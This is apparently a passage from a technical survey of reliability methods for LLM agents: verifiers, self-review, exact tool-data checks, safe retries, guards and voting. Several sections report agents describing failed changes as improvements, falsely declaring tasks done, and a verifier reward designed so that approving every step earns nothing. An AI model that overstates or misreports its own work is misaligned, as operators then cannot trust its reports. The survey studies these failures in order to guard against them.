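The last verifier catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags only 5% of correct steps, but the agent would do better without it because correct steps greatly outnumber wrong ones. Out of 1,000 steps, 20 are wrong. The verifier catches 16 of these, and the agent repairs 12. But the verifier also flags 49 of the 980 correct steps, and the agent damages about 15 of those.

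A check helps only if (1 − p)cr is greater than pfb. In this example, with b = 0.3, the false-alarm rate has to stay below about 4%. If the agent got 99.8% of steps right instead of 98%, the limit for the same verifier would fall to about 0.4%, so a verifier that helps a less accurate agent can harm a more accurate one.

The breakage rate matters as much as the false-alarm rate, and it is harder to guess. Cuadron and Gupta (2026) estimated it for coding agents in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. Their benchmark has 280 chains of 20 requests, and each request builds on the code the agent left after the previous one. In one experiment, they rejected correct work at random and told the agent that verification had failed. About 98% of these needless repair rounds left the work passing, which puts b at about 0.02.

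With b = 0.02, the last row of the table would show 64% instead of 32%. Even a verifier that rejected half of all correct steps would leave the success rate at 41%, slightly better than with no check. The pattern was much the same in the experiment, where rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered the completion rate by at most 2 percentage points. Rejecting half of them removed most of the benefit of checking, but the completion rate never fell below the rate without checks. The experiment covered two models on 100 chains, and the agents could run code and tests before resubmitting. Agents may break correct work much more often when they edit a long document by rewriting it.

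Cuadron and Gupta also measured how much accurate feedback helps agents. Without feedback, ten models completed 51% of chains on average. When the agent received only a "verification failed" message after each failed request, with one chance to repair it, the average rose to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 to 22 percentage points across models. After a successful repair, later requests failed no more often than they did on code that had been right from the start.

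With repairs, the share of chains in which a previously passing test broke rose by 3 to 9 percentage points, because an agent fixing one feature can damage another. The formula leaves this out because it assumes that each repair affects only its own step.

### What Leni measured

Dastidar is Leni's chief executive, so the study is a vendor's test of its own product. It does publish unfavourable runs and correct an inflated score from an earlier company report. On 400 spreadsheet tasks, the loop ran 397 times with these results:

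| | Result was correct | Result was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepted it | 357 | 32 |
| Verifier flagged it | 0 | 8 (6 repaired) |

The verifier caught 8 of 40 errors (c = 0.20), and the agent repaired 6 of those 8 (r = 0.75). The verifier raised no false alarms on the 357 correct results, so f is probably below about 1%. These rates are for whole tasks, so the table's second row, which uses them in a calculation for single steps, is only an illustration.

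Rescuing six of the 400 tasks added 1.5 percentage points to the score. The whole system scored 91.25%, 11 points more than the same model on its own (80.25%), so the other 9.5 points came from better prompts and the rest of the software around the model. This split is rough, because the 80.25% comes from a public leaderboard entry with a three-line prompt, not from a run in Leni's harness, and Dastidar treats differences of less than about 3 points between runs as unresolved.

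Catching more errors would have raised the score more than repairing more of those already caught. If the verifier had caught the 32 errors it missed, and the agent had repaired them at the same rate as the other caught errors, the score would have risen by 6 points. Repairing the two errors that the verifier caught but the agent didn't fix would have added only half a point.

When Dastidar then gave the comparing stage to the model that had written the workbook, rescues fell from 6 to 2. In a separate test, with questions built on made-up premises, the share of premises that the system correctly rejected fell by 4 to 5 points after a similar swap. Dastidar concludes that the verifier should be independent of the model whose work it checks, but these were single internal runs. The small verifier had not written the workbook, but it also had special training for the job, so either difference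 could explain the results. Testing a general model that had not written the workbook would have separated the two explanations, but the study didn't do this.

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) comes close to that missing test. A verifier with a fresh context, without the builder's conversation, found more planted faults in software than the builder's own tests did, doing better on 11 faults and worse on 1, with 34 ties. A verifier from another provider did worse than one using the same model as the builder, doing worse on 13 faults and better on none. A fresh context therefore seems to help, but using a model from another provider doesn't help by itself. The researchers planted the faults because the builder had made none, so the results may not carry over to mistakes a model makes naturally.

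### Reviewing one's own answer

The drop from 6 rescues to 2 fits an older finding. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to review their own answers and try again with no new information. GPT-4's accuracy on school arithmetic problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. Every model was less accurate after the reviews than before them on every benchmark.

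Huang and colleagues found that some earlier papers reporting gains from the same procedure had used the correct answers to decide when to stop. The model therefore could not change a right answer to a wrong one, which sets f to zero in the formula. With the correct answers used this way, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5%.

Newer results are more mixed. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open-weight models on reading comprehension, arithmetic and causal inference. A second pass lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. Zhang reports a recovery rate, the share of wrong answers that the second pass repairs, and a harm rate, the share of right answers that it spoils. These correspond to cr and fb, and Zhang's equation for the change in accuracy is the verification formula with p subtracted from both sides. Two of the cases show how much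 depends on the starting point:

| | Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | Llama 3.1 70B, reading |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 17.4% | 89.3% |
| Wrong answers repaired | 35% | 35% |
| Right answers spoiled | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

The larger model repaired the same share of its errors and spoiled far fewer of its right answers, but it still lost accuracy because it had so few errors to repair. (Some of Zhang's runs had tight limits on output length, so part of a gain may come from the extra room to work, not from better judgement.)

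Self-review can work well when an answer is easy to test against explicit rules. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on logic puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. A second pass removed about two-thirds of the errors on average. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and it changed no right answers to wrong ones. But on multiple-choice reasoning questions, the same model changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. In a word game, it replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns and scored lower.

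The title of Huang and colleagues' paper is therefore too strong as a general rule for current models. A model can correct itself when it can apply a definite test, which gives it a high c and a low f. Without such a test, its revised answer is mostly another guess, and the more accurate the model already is, the more accuracy it can lose by revising.

### The verifier's information

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines an outside signal as an observation that originates outside the inference that produced the answer. A test result qualifies, but a second model's critique of the same text doesn't, because it adds another opinion without new evidence.

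In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an agent repeatedly edit a website's sign-up page. A program that the agent could not access simulated how many visitors would sign up. The agent described all 54 of its changes as improvements, but simulated sign-ups stayed level or fell after 56% of them.

A stronger judge model didn't solve the problem. It read the page files, the changes and its own past verdicts, and was told to reject any change without good evidence. But 44% of the changes it accepted reduced sign-ups, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. On a second task, where the files showed whether a change had worked, it wrongly accepted no changes. This was a small pilot, and the simulated visitors followed a fixed formula that couldn't be learned from reading the page. The 44% is therefore weak evidence about judges in general, but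 the contrast between the two tasks supports giving a verifier better information before giving it a better model.

Ten leading models did little better than chance at reviewing code in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, even though a verifier that reads code has more evidence to work with. The models judged pairs of implementations of the same request, one right and one wrong, and were correct 53% of the time. The lenient models, including all four Claude models, accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The strict ones, all from OpenAI, rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code.

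This seems to conflict with the result that a fresh verifier found more planted faults than the builder did. One likely reason is that Cuadron and Gupta used wrong implementations that an agent had already submitted as finished, usually after its own tests had passed, so the easy mistakes were gone. A reviewer added at the end of an agent's work is also left with the harder mistakes.

### Finding the mistake in a long run

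Ideally, a verifier for long runs both detects errors and locates them. Rahman and colleagues gave six general models whole trajectories from their annotated runs and asked each model to name the first wrong step, if there was one. The best results were 26.8% on software runs (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 32.3% on terminal runs (GPT-5.5). On the biology runs, which averaged only 10 steps, GPT-5.5 reached 63.2%.

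The models were often close. GPT-5.5 identified the exact step in 21.9% of flawed software runs and came within three steps in 48.7%. That may be good enough for a person debugging a run, but it's less useful to a harness that has to decide automatically how far back to go.

Judging whether a run contained any mistake was easier, but the models made different kinds of errors. On software runs, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the flawed runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 caught 32%. The published precision figures imply that GPT-5.5 also wrongly flagged about 55% of the flawless runs, and Opus 4.6 about 17%.

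About half of the benchmark's software runs contained a mistake, which makes flags look more trustworthy than they would be in ordinary use. If only one run in ten contained a mistake, about one in seven of GPT-5.5's flags would point to a real mistake at these rates.

Rahman and colleagues also trained their own verifier, Scout, which has 4 billion parameters and is far smaller than the general models. They first trained it on about 1,900 annotated software and terminal runs, then trained it further on the same runs with a reward for correct labels. The reward's design matters because most steps in a run are correct. If the reward averaged the scores for recognising correct steps and catching wrong ones, a model could earn half of it by approving every step. For flawed runs, the researchers multiplied the two scores, so approving every step earned nothing for step labels.

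On software and terminal runs kept out of its training data, Scout located first mistakes better than the general models did. It could also locate them in the biology runs, a field it had not seen in training. The researchers then used it to choose among several attempts at the same task:

| Method | Terminal tasks solved | Software tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.8% | 75.6% |
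| Best attempt according to Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 75.8% |
| Best attempt according to Scout | 90.2% | 78.0% |

The gain on terminal tasks is large, but there were only 89 of them. The software gain is smaller than it looks, since a single attempt by another agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash, solved 76.8% of the tasks. Choosing among attempts is also easier than checking a run in progress, because the verifier only has to rank a good attempt above a bad one and nothing has to be repaired. This approach works only if at least one attempt is good and the rejected ones have no lasting effects, so it can't be used for tasks like issuing refunds.

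### Exact checks on tool data

Some checks need no judgement. Suppose an agent queries a database of tissue samples for the number of liver samples from 2024. The documentation gives a slightly wrong name for the year filter, so the database ignores the filter and returns all 120 liver samples. The reply has a normal success code and no sign of the error.

Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, found at least one fault of this general kind in 11 of 15 public research databases. In the worst case, the count was 691 times too large. Their harness, SilentGuard, checks each count by sending extra queries and testing whether

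count(liver and 2024) + count(liver and not 2024) = count(liver).

If the database ignores the year, each of the three queries returns 120, and the test fails because two of the counts add up to 240 instead of matching the third. The harness repeats the test once in case the fault was temporary. If the test fails again, the harness withholds the number and reports to the agent that it could not be verified. From then on, the harness accepts only counts that have passed the test, and after two more failed attempts it reports that the count cannot be determined.

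The researchers compared several ways of using such evidence, with seven open-weight models and faults that repeated on every call:

| Treatment of a suspect count | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% |
| A judge model without the extra counts warns the agent | 71.7% |
| A judge model without the extra counts can block the answer | 70.8% |
| A judge model with the extra counts warns the agent | 71.2% |
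| A judge model with the extra counts can block the answer | 6.1% |
| The count test warns the agent | 70.1% |
| The count test warns, and the prompt allows "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
| SilentGuard withholds the count | 1.7% |

Neither evidence nor blocking helped much alone. With the extra counts, the judge flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs, but the agent still reported the suspect number in 77.4% of the runs it flagged. Allowing agents to give no answer greatly reduced wrong answers on average, but the share of wrong answers still ranged from 0% to 59% across models. With SilentGuard, it was below 4% for every model.

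Stronger models had the same problem. With no check, GPT-5.6 Sol gave wrong answers in 89.4% of faulty runs, more than the open-weight average. A warning cut this to 11.3% but made the model too cautious, and its accuracy on fault-free tasks fell from 98.6% to 77.8%. With SilentGuard, the model gave no wrong answers and solved every fault-free task.

The check leaves more questions unanswered. Under faults, SilentGuard's open-weight agents answered "unknown" in 95.8% of runs, and correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Accuracy on fault-free tasks stayed at 84.9%, so the overall loss of correct answers depends on how common faults are. If a quarter of tasks hit a fault, the reported rates give about 68 right and 22 wrong answers per 100 tasks without the check, and about 64 right and 2 wrong with it. Most operators would probably accept losing four right answers to avoid twenty wrong ones.

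A check can sometimes prevent wrong answers without leaving the question unanswered. On nine real databases with slightly wrong documentation, SilentGuard cut wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3% and raised correct ones from 3.5% to 69.5%. The improvement came from a simpler test, which did just as well when used alone. It compares each filter name with the database's published list and rejects unknown names before the query runs, so the agent can try another name.

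An exact check catches only the faults that violate it. The researchers wrote six new types of fault after finishing the design of SilentGuard's harness. On these faults, wrong counts got through in 24.5% of cases with the harness and 61.1% without it. Every wrong count that the harness missed came from a fault that left the sum intact. For example, if a database ignores empty records in all three queries, the numbers can still add up. The researchers also had the harness repair suspect counts by another route. On the new faults, 49 of its repairs were wrong but marked as verified, which is arguably worse than no answer.

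### No "done" without a passed check

The same approach can apply to the agent's final claim of success. *Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026) describes a harness that won't let an agent report success until a set of checks has run and passed. At the start, a model turns the user's goal into a sequence of stages, each with a check that a computer can run. The agent works through the stages one at a time. If it can't pass a check within a set number of tries, the harness stops the run and records why. An agent that silently skipped a missing invoice file could not declare the job finished, as long as one of the checks covered that file.

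Deng proves that a run which ends in "done" has met its goal if three conditions hold:

- Every check is sound, so it never passes when its stage's condition is false.
- The harness allows "done" only after every check along the way has actually run and passed.
- The plan covers the goal, which means that the stages' conditions together imply it.

This follows because every check passed (the second condition), a check passes only if what it tests for is true (the first), and these facts together imply that the goal is met (the third). An overly strict check can cause a needless stop but not a false success.

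The third condition is the hardest to meet because a model writes the plan. In early tests, a weak model turned a request for a file called "hello.py" into checks for "hellopy.py". It also reduced a list of dangerous file paths that a program had to reject to a single check, which one line of code could satisfy. The agent passed these checks without cheating but still failed the task. Deng therefore added an audit that compares the plan with the wording of the goal before work begins. A simple script looks for missing file names and requirements, and a language model looks for subtler gaps.

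Deng compared Autopilot with two other systems on 70 coding tasks, running each system five times per task with each of three models. Reflexion has an agent write notes on its failures and try again. StateFlow works in stages, like Autopilot, but doesn't require the agent to pass a check before reporting that it is done. Autopilot falsely reported success in 0.95% of its 1,050 runs, compared with 8.1% for Reflexion and 25.05% for StateFlow.

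Autopilot stopped without a result in 928 runs. In 750 runs on 50 real software issues, it solved none and falsely reported success five times. On 20 small programming tasks, it completed the task and reported this correctly in 27% of runs, but its rate of false success (1.7%) was not clearly lower than StateFlow's (3.3%).

Deng credits the required checks for the low rate of false success, but most runs never reached them. In 866 of the 928 stopped runs, the audit rejected the plan before the agent took any action. StateFlow had no such audit, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the checks from that of refusing most of the work. The audit was also too strict. In a smaller pilot, it blocked 7 of 35 runs that would otherwise have produced a correct program. The ten-minute limit on each run probably made the software issues harder for all three systems.

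A stopped run does less harm than a false report of success if someone is there to take over. Deng reasonably argues that a recorded stop is easier to recover from than a bad patch already in use. But the false-success rate means little without the share of tasks completed, because a harness that refused every task would have a false-success rate of zero.

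## Retrying, undoing and voting

A check can find a mistake, but something still has to correct it. The harness can repeat the action, undo its effects, or sample several answers from the model before acting and use the one with the most votes. Retrying is safe if a second attempt can't repeat the effect of the first. Undoing works if the harness can reverse everything the mistake changed. Voting works if, at every step, the model is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one.

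### A payment that times out

Suppose an agent pays a supplier's invoice of $2,000. The bank moves the money, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, and the harness reports a timeout. The agent can't tell from the error whether the payment went through, and if it tries again, the supplier gets $4,000.

One remedy is an idempotency key, a label that the harness attaches to the payment and to every retry of it. A bank that supports these keys pays only once for each key. The other remedy is for the harness to check the list of recent payments first and retry only if this one is missing.

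Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, tested the two remedies together on simulated business tools. One task was to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. The tools could time out after acting, show a change late, carry out only part of an action, or conflict with somebody else's change. At the highest of three fault levels, the chance of a timeout was 35%. The researchers ran each combination of task, fault level and method 25 times, 300 runs in all, and allowed one retry per operation.

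At the highest fault level, checking before retrying cut the share of runs with a duplicate action from 72% to 20% on the customer task and from 76% to 20% on the invoice task. The completion rate on the customer task rose from 64% to 100%. The invoice task nearly always succeeded with either method, so scoring only the final result would have missed the duplicates in about three-quarters of its blind-retry runs.

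The comparison favors the remedy because the blind-retry agent was instructed to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. A capable agent without that instruction might well check before paying again. The samples are also small. The paper describes the drop in duplicates as significant in every setting, but its table gives p values slightly above 0.05 for two of the six.

In a separate test on the customer task, Mansoor and colleagues compared three policies at the medium fault level:

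| After an unclear failure | Tasks completed | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Retry blindly | about 58% | about 42% |
| Check, then retry if the action is missing | about 72% | about 28% |
| Check, and report failure if the action is missing | about 80% | 20% |

The difference between the last two could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign here that the retry added anything. Most of the benefit came from finding out what had already happened.

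The check can be wrong too. If the bank's list takes a minute to update, a check after ten seconds misses the payment, and the harness pays again. The researchers therefore let the check return yes, no or "unknown", and if the result is "unknown", the harness waits and checks again.

### Acting on outdated information

An agent can also act on information that was correct when the agent read it but has since changed. Suppose it reads that a manager has approved an invoice, plans for a minute, and pays just after the manager withdraws the approval. A guard can catch this by comparing the record at the moment of payment with what the agent read. However, most changes to a record don't affect whether an action is safe, so a guard that blocks actions after any change will stop a lot of legitimate work.

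*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) measured this on a real database with sixteen operations, such as deleting a file, granting someone access, or putting a validated copy of some data into use. Just before each write, a second program changed something. Some changes made the action unsafe, such as a new validation that the data failed. Others were harmless, such as an update to an audit counter on the same record. The researchers also tested five hazards that the written safety conditions did not cover.

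| The guard blocks an action if | Harmless changes that led to a block | Uncovered hazards caught |
|---|---|---|
| a change counter for the whole database has moved | 100% | 3 of 5 |
| the record has changed since the agent read it | 80% | 3 of 5 |
| the written safety conditions no longer hold | 0% | 0 of 5 |

All three guards stopped every unsafe write that the written conditions covered. With no guard, 45.5% of the actions were unsafe.

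The 80% figure depends on the design of the test. The second guard blocks after any harmless change to the record and ignores changes elsewhere, so the figure is the share of harmless changes that touched the record. In a real system, it would depend on how often the record changes.

The third guard is the most precise, but it covers only what somebody thought to write down. In one of the five hazards, another job started using a file just before the agent deleted it, and this guard let the deletion through in all 20 trials. If nobody can reverse an action, the second guard may be worth using despite its false alarms.

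The check and the write also need to be a single operation. When the harness checked the conditions in one command and wrote in the next, and the researchers placed the change between the two, 45.5% of actions were unsafe, the same as with no guard. With more natural timing, at most 0.2% were unsafe, presumably because the gap is so short. The harness should keep its own note of which version of the record the agent read. When the guard relied on the version number that the model wrote in its request, 4.9% of decisions ended in an unsafe write, because small models sometimes wrote a wrong number that happened to match the new version.

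A blocked agent may try the same action again. Zheng and colleagues tested how four small models responded to a block when no retry was safe. When the block message contained only a notice that the version had changed and a possibly outdated copy of the record, the models repeated the unsafe action 48.2% of the time. When it contained the current state and the failed condition, they did so 1.6% of the time. The guard would have blocked these retries, but each one wastes a step.

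### What a restore leaves behind

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a run, including the conversation so far, the agent's notes and sometimes the files in its workspace. To restore it, the harness discards everything that came later and lets the agent continue from the copy. This works well for a coding agent in a sealed sandbox, because the copy can include everything the agent can change.

The payment agent can change much more than that. Suppose the harness saves a checkpoint at step 10. At step 12 the agent pays the wrong supplier, and at step 13 it emails that supplier a confirmation. A check finds the mistake at step 20, and the harness restores the checkpoint. The supplier still has the money and the email, but the agent's input no longer mentions either. Like the models that Pakhomov and colleagues gave a rewritten history, the agent therefore has no reason to repair the damage.

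The agent may also repeat its mistake. If it chose the wrong one of two suppliers with similar names at step 4, the checkpoint from step 10 contains that choice, and the agent will probably pay the wrong supplier again. This is a common problem, since Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs. The harness has to go back to before step 4 or add a note on what went wrong, which should also list the actions that have already taken effect.

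Restoring the agent's environment too would solve this, but it is often impractical (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026, *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*). For example, a bank will not restore its records to the previous day's state because an agent made a mistake.

The remaining option is a compensating action, a new action that offsets an earlier one, such as refunding a charge or correcting a misleading email. In database engineering, a "saga" is a sequence of steps that each have a compensating action prepared in advance. If the fourth step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the third, second and first steps, usually in that order. An agent's harness would have to log each action before running it, in a record that a restore doesn't erase. Zheng and colleagues mention sagas as an existing technique but did not test one.

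Compensation seldom restores everything to how it was. The wrong supplier has to agree to return the money, and a correction goes to people who have already read the first email. In the airline example, reversing an improper refund means charging the customer's card again, probably against the customer's wishes, and by then someone else may have bought the seat on the return flight. The compensating action can also time out, and retrying it without checking whether it went through could refund a customer twice.

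It is usually better to delay irreversible actions. The agent can prepare the payment and draft the email, and the harness can hold both until every check has passed. If the checks find a mistake, it has wasted only the agent's time.

### Limits on repeated attempts

Agents often repeat actions that have already failed. Bhandari and colleagues used a judge model to review runs by two agents on 36 hard terminal tasks. It flagged looping, such as rerunning a failed command, in 24% of the first agent's runs and 42% of the second's. It also flagged retrying without working out why the first attempt failed, in 17% and 44% of their runs, respectively.

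Each retry usually helps much less than the one before. Suppose half of all failures are temporary, like an overloaded server, and each retry fixes 60% of the temporary failures that remain. The other half are permanent, like a closed account. The first retry fixes 30% of all failures, the second another 12%, the third about 5% and the fourth about 2%. Permanent failures make up a growing share of those left, while each retry still costs money and may repeat a side effect.

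The cap on attempts should therefore be low and should count every attempt at the same goal. If it counts only identical calls, an agent that changes the payment reference gets a fresh set of attempts. The cap should also cover restores, or the harness could return to the same bad plan indefinitely. Some failures should not be retried. The wrapper that Mansoor and colleagues built stops as soon as a tool reports a definite failure and retries only when the outcome is unclear. Once the attempts run out, the harness should stop the run and report which actions took effect, so a person can take over without paying the invoice again.

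### A million steps without an error

Voting is meant to correct a mistake before it has any effect. The harness asks the model the same question several times and carries out only the winning answer. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and the researchers required every one to be correct.

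They gave each move its own call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering:

1. The harness sends the model the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, but no earlier history.
2. The model replies with the next move and the position that results from it.
3. The harness discards the reply if it is malformed or longer than 750 tokens.
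4. The harness keeps sampling replies until one answer has three more votes than any other. It then passes the winning position to the next call.

The system made every move correctly. Each call starts afresh, so earlier mistakes and a growing history can't make later steps harder the way they did in the experiments by Sinha and colleagues and by Zhao.

The effect of the vote is easy to work out for two competing answers. Suppose each call gives the right answer with probability p and the same wrong answer with probability 1 − p, and an answer needs a lead of k votes to win. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins. If it contains w wrong votes, it contains w + k right ones, so its probability is

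p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w.

Now swap every vote, so that the wrong answer wins instead. The probability of the swapped sequence is

(1 − p)^(w+k) × p^w.

The original sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the swapped one, whatever the value of w. Every sequence that the right answer wins has such a partner, so the right answer is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely to win the vote as the wrong one. Its chance of winning is therefore 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). If this holds independently at each of s steps, the chance of getting all of them right is

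(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s).

For a model that is right 99% of the time and a task of a million steps, this gives:

| Lead needed (k) | Chance that a step goes wrong | Average votes per step | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 2.04 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 3.06 | 36% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 4.08 | 99% |

Going from a lead of three to a lead of four costs about one more call per step and raises the chance of a perfect run from 36% to 99%. Each further vote in the lead allows about 99 times as many steps at the same success rate. This is a much better return than p^n offers, and it doesn't require a better model. (GPT-4.1 mini's shorter replies were wrong about once in 1,000 steps. At that rate, a lead of three gives a 99.9% chance of a perfect run.)

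### Three objections and the replies

Meyerson and colleagues put a complete strategy in every prompt: move the smallest disk one peg clockwise on every other turn, and in between make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. Most real tasks come without such a plan. The researchers reply that they wanted to test whether models can carry out a plan, separately from whether they can find one. They also report an early experiment in which GPT-4.1 mini split multiplication problems into parts itself and voted on both the splits and the answers. With enough votes, it solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This is some evidence that models can also find a plan, but multiplication splits into parts more neatly than most office work.

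A second objection is that every step was tiny. The method requires steps small enough that the model is likely to find the right answer and no wrong answer is more likely than the right one. The researchers accept this and leave open which important tasks can't be divided so finely. They also suggest that small steps are safer, because a model that is given only one step can do little harm.

Shared errors are the most serious problem because a single step that the model usually gets wrong can spoil a run of a million steps. The formula assumes that p is above one half at every step. If the model gets a step right only 40% of the time, the right answer wins the vote 23% of the time when the winner needs a lead of three and 16% of the time when it needs a lead of four, so requiring a larger lead makes the result worse.

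The puzzle came close to having one. On most steps the vote ended quickly, but one step needed 18 votes. In the published examples of wrong answers, the model read a peg's list of disks from the wrong end and took the bottom disk for the top one. The researchers' main defence was to discard long or malformed replies, because they thought a model that has made a mistake in its reasoning tends to produce both. The first two votes were both wrong on more steps than chance would predict, and the strict format check reduced the number of such steps. The researchers also suggest rewording the prompt between votes or using different models, but tested neither.

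In the airline example, the model might take "any part of the trip" to mean the whole trip. Ten samples would then mostly agree on the improper refund. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows with a mathematical model that if voters share some of their errors, a majority vote has an error rate above zero no matter how many of them vote. Shared errors seem common in ordinary agent work too, since repeated runs of the same task in METR's data usually either all succeeded or all failed.

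### Voting on other tasks

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) applied the same voting rule to another puzzle, in which red and blue checkers must swap sides on a one-dimensional board. The researchers also supplied the strategy and made one call per move. With voting, OpenAI's o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 11 checkers on each side, which take 143 moves, but only 16% of puzzles with 12 on each side, which take 168. The model got most moves right almost every time, but it got a few wrong more than half the time, usually because it miscounted a long row of same-coloured checkers.

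When the votes on a move disagreed, LEAD had the model work out eight moves in a row, from both the current position and the one before it, and used those sequences to vote again on the disputed move. Success rose from 76% to 100% on the smaller puzzle and from 16% to 56% on the larger one, but the method used about four times as many tokens. Which moves were hard also varied by model, which supports mixing models in a vote. The result depends on the worst step, so a million correct steps on one puzzle are little evidence that a model can get 168 steps right on another.

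Voting has worked well on at least one other long calculation with a known plan. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), a model computed an MD5 hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, through 196 dependent calls with a three-way vote on each operation. In ordinary work, though, many different actions can be right. *DIANOIA* (2026) reports that voting among five samples added only 2 points on short programming tasks and half a point on a test of tool calls, partly because correct programs can differ in their text, which splits the vote.

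*Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (Lee, Erdogan and colleagues, 2026) tested voting on agents that browse websites. On one benchmark, voting among ten candidate actions at every step raised the share of tasks solved from 38.8% to 43.2% and used almost ten times as many tokens. On a second benchmark, with longer tasks, the share fell from 22.6% to 15.1% with 20 candidates, although that result is from a single run. The researchers suspect that equivalent actions with different wording split the vote, even though they used a language model to group such actions.

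Results were better when the same model compared the candidates and chose one whenever the votes on a step were divided. This solved 47.9% of tasks on the first benchmark, with less than half the tokens of the ten-way vote, and 32.0% on the second. Those figures use the best of several cut-offs for "divided", and the average over all cut-offs on the first benchmark was 45.6%. Having the model choose on every step was less effective. In runs where it overruled a strong majority at least once, the agent solved 35.0% of tasks, compared with 46.9% in the other runs. Disagreement between samples is therefore a useful sign of which steps need extra computation, as long as the model's errors on a step aren't all the same.

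Bhandari and colleagues replaced the vote with a stronger model, which chose each action from four or eight candidates before any of them ran. On 89 terminal tasks, this raised one agent's success rate from 47.5% to 55.2% and another's from 73.3% to 77.9%. The agents also took 40% to 50% fewer steps and looped much less. But the runs used 3.6 to 8.7 times as many output tokens, and both of the stronger models solve more than 80% of these tasks on their own. An operator who can afford to have one of them supervise every step would probably do better to have it do the task instead.

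## Whether better models make checks unnecessary

A model strong enough to work without a supervisor may not need much of the rest of its harness either. Some developers argue along these lines:

1. Models make fewer errors with each generation.
2. Harness parts that make up for a weaker model's errors become a burden on a stronger one.
3. Developers should therefore remove guardrails as models improve.

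Newer models make fewer errors on average. Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons are growing quickly, and GPT-5 broke the airline's rules less than half as often as GPT-4o. But some kinds of error are declining more slowly. In the Princeton study, newer models were hardly more consistent than older ones.

The second premise follows partly from the arithmetic of verifiers, by which a check that helped one model can harm its more accurate successor.

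### What Anthropic removed and kept

The fullest account of simplifying a harness as models improved comes from Anthropic, where a developer had agents build whole applications over several hours. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to stop before the work was done when it judged that it was running out of context, so the harness periodically cleared the context and started a fresh agent with a written handover. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly did not stop early, so the developer removed these resets.

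The next harness divided the work among three agents. A planner expanded a short request into a specification, and a generator built one feature at a time in "sprints". An evaluator clicked through the running application and failed any sprint that scored too low. The developer asked this harness and a single agent, both using Opus 4.5, for a program that makes video games. The harness cost over 20 times as much. It produced a playable game with some rough physics, while characters in the single agent's game didn't respond to the controls.

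The developer then tried to simplify the harness. Cutting it back radically gave worse results and made it hard to tell which parts mattered, so the developer began removing one part at a time. Opus 4.6 came out during this work, and with it the developer dropped the sprints and moved the evaluator to the end of the build. The generator then worked coherently for over two hours on a music production program, in a run that took about four hours and cost $124. The evaluator still found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button didn't record anything. The developer also kept the planner, because without it the generator built applications with fewer features.

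*Agent Harness Design* (Anthropic, 2026) argues most strongly for pruning the harness. It says that structure left over from earlier models can hold a better model back, so developers should keep asking "what can I stop doing?" On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% regardless of how much room it had for summaries of its own history. With the same setup, Opus 4.5 scored 68% and Opus 4.6 scored 84%. In another comparison, Opus 4.6 scored 45.3% when the harness passed it every tool result and 61.6% when it could write code to filter the results first.

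The filtering result is better evidence for the second premise than the rise from 43% to 84%, because it shows that a harness decision lowered a model's score. The rise shows only that newer models do better in an unchanged harness. The evidence from the application builds is weaker still, because it rests on one developer's judgement of a few builds, and the sprints were removed at the same time as a new model arrived.

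The largest cut was to Claude Code's system prompt. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports removing over 80% of it for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on the company's coding evaluations. Some of the old instructions had conflicted with each other or with users' requests. But the cut removed instructions, not guardrails. Anthropic had written some of its strong guidance to prevent disasters such as deleted files, and a coding score can easily miss a rare deletion. In Salle and colleagues' runs, scores barely changed even as summaries lost the rules.

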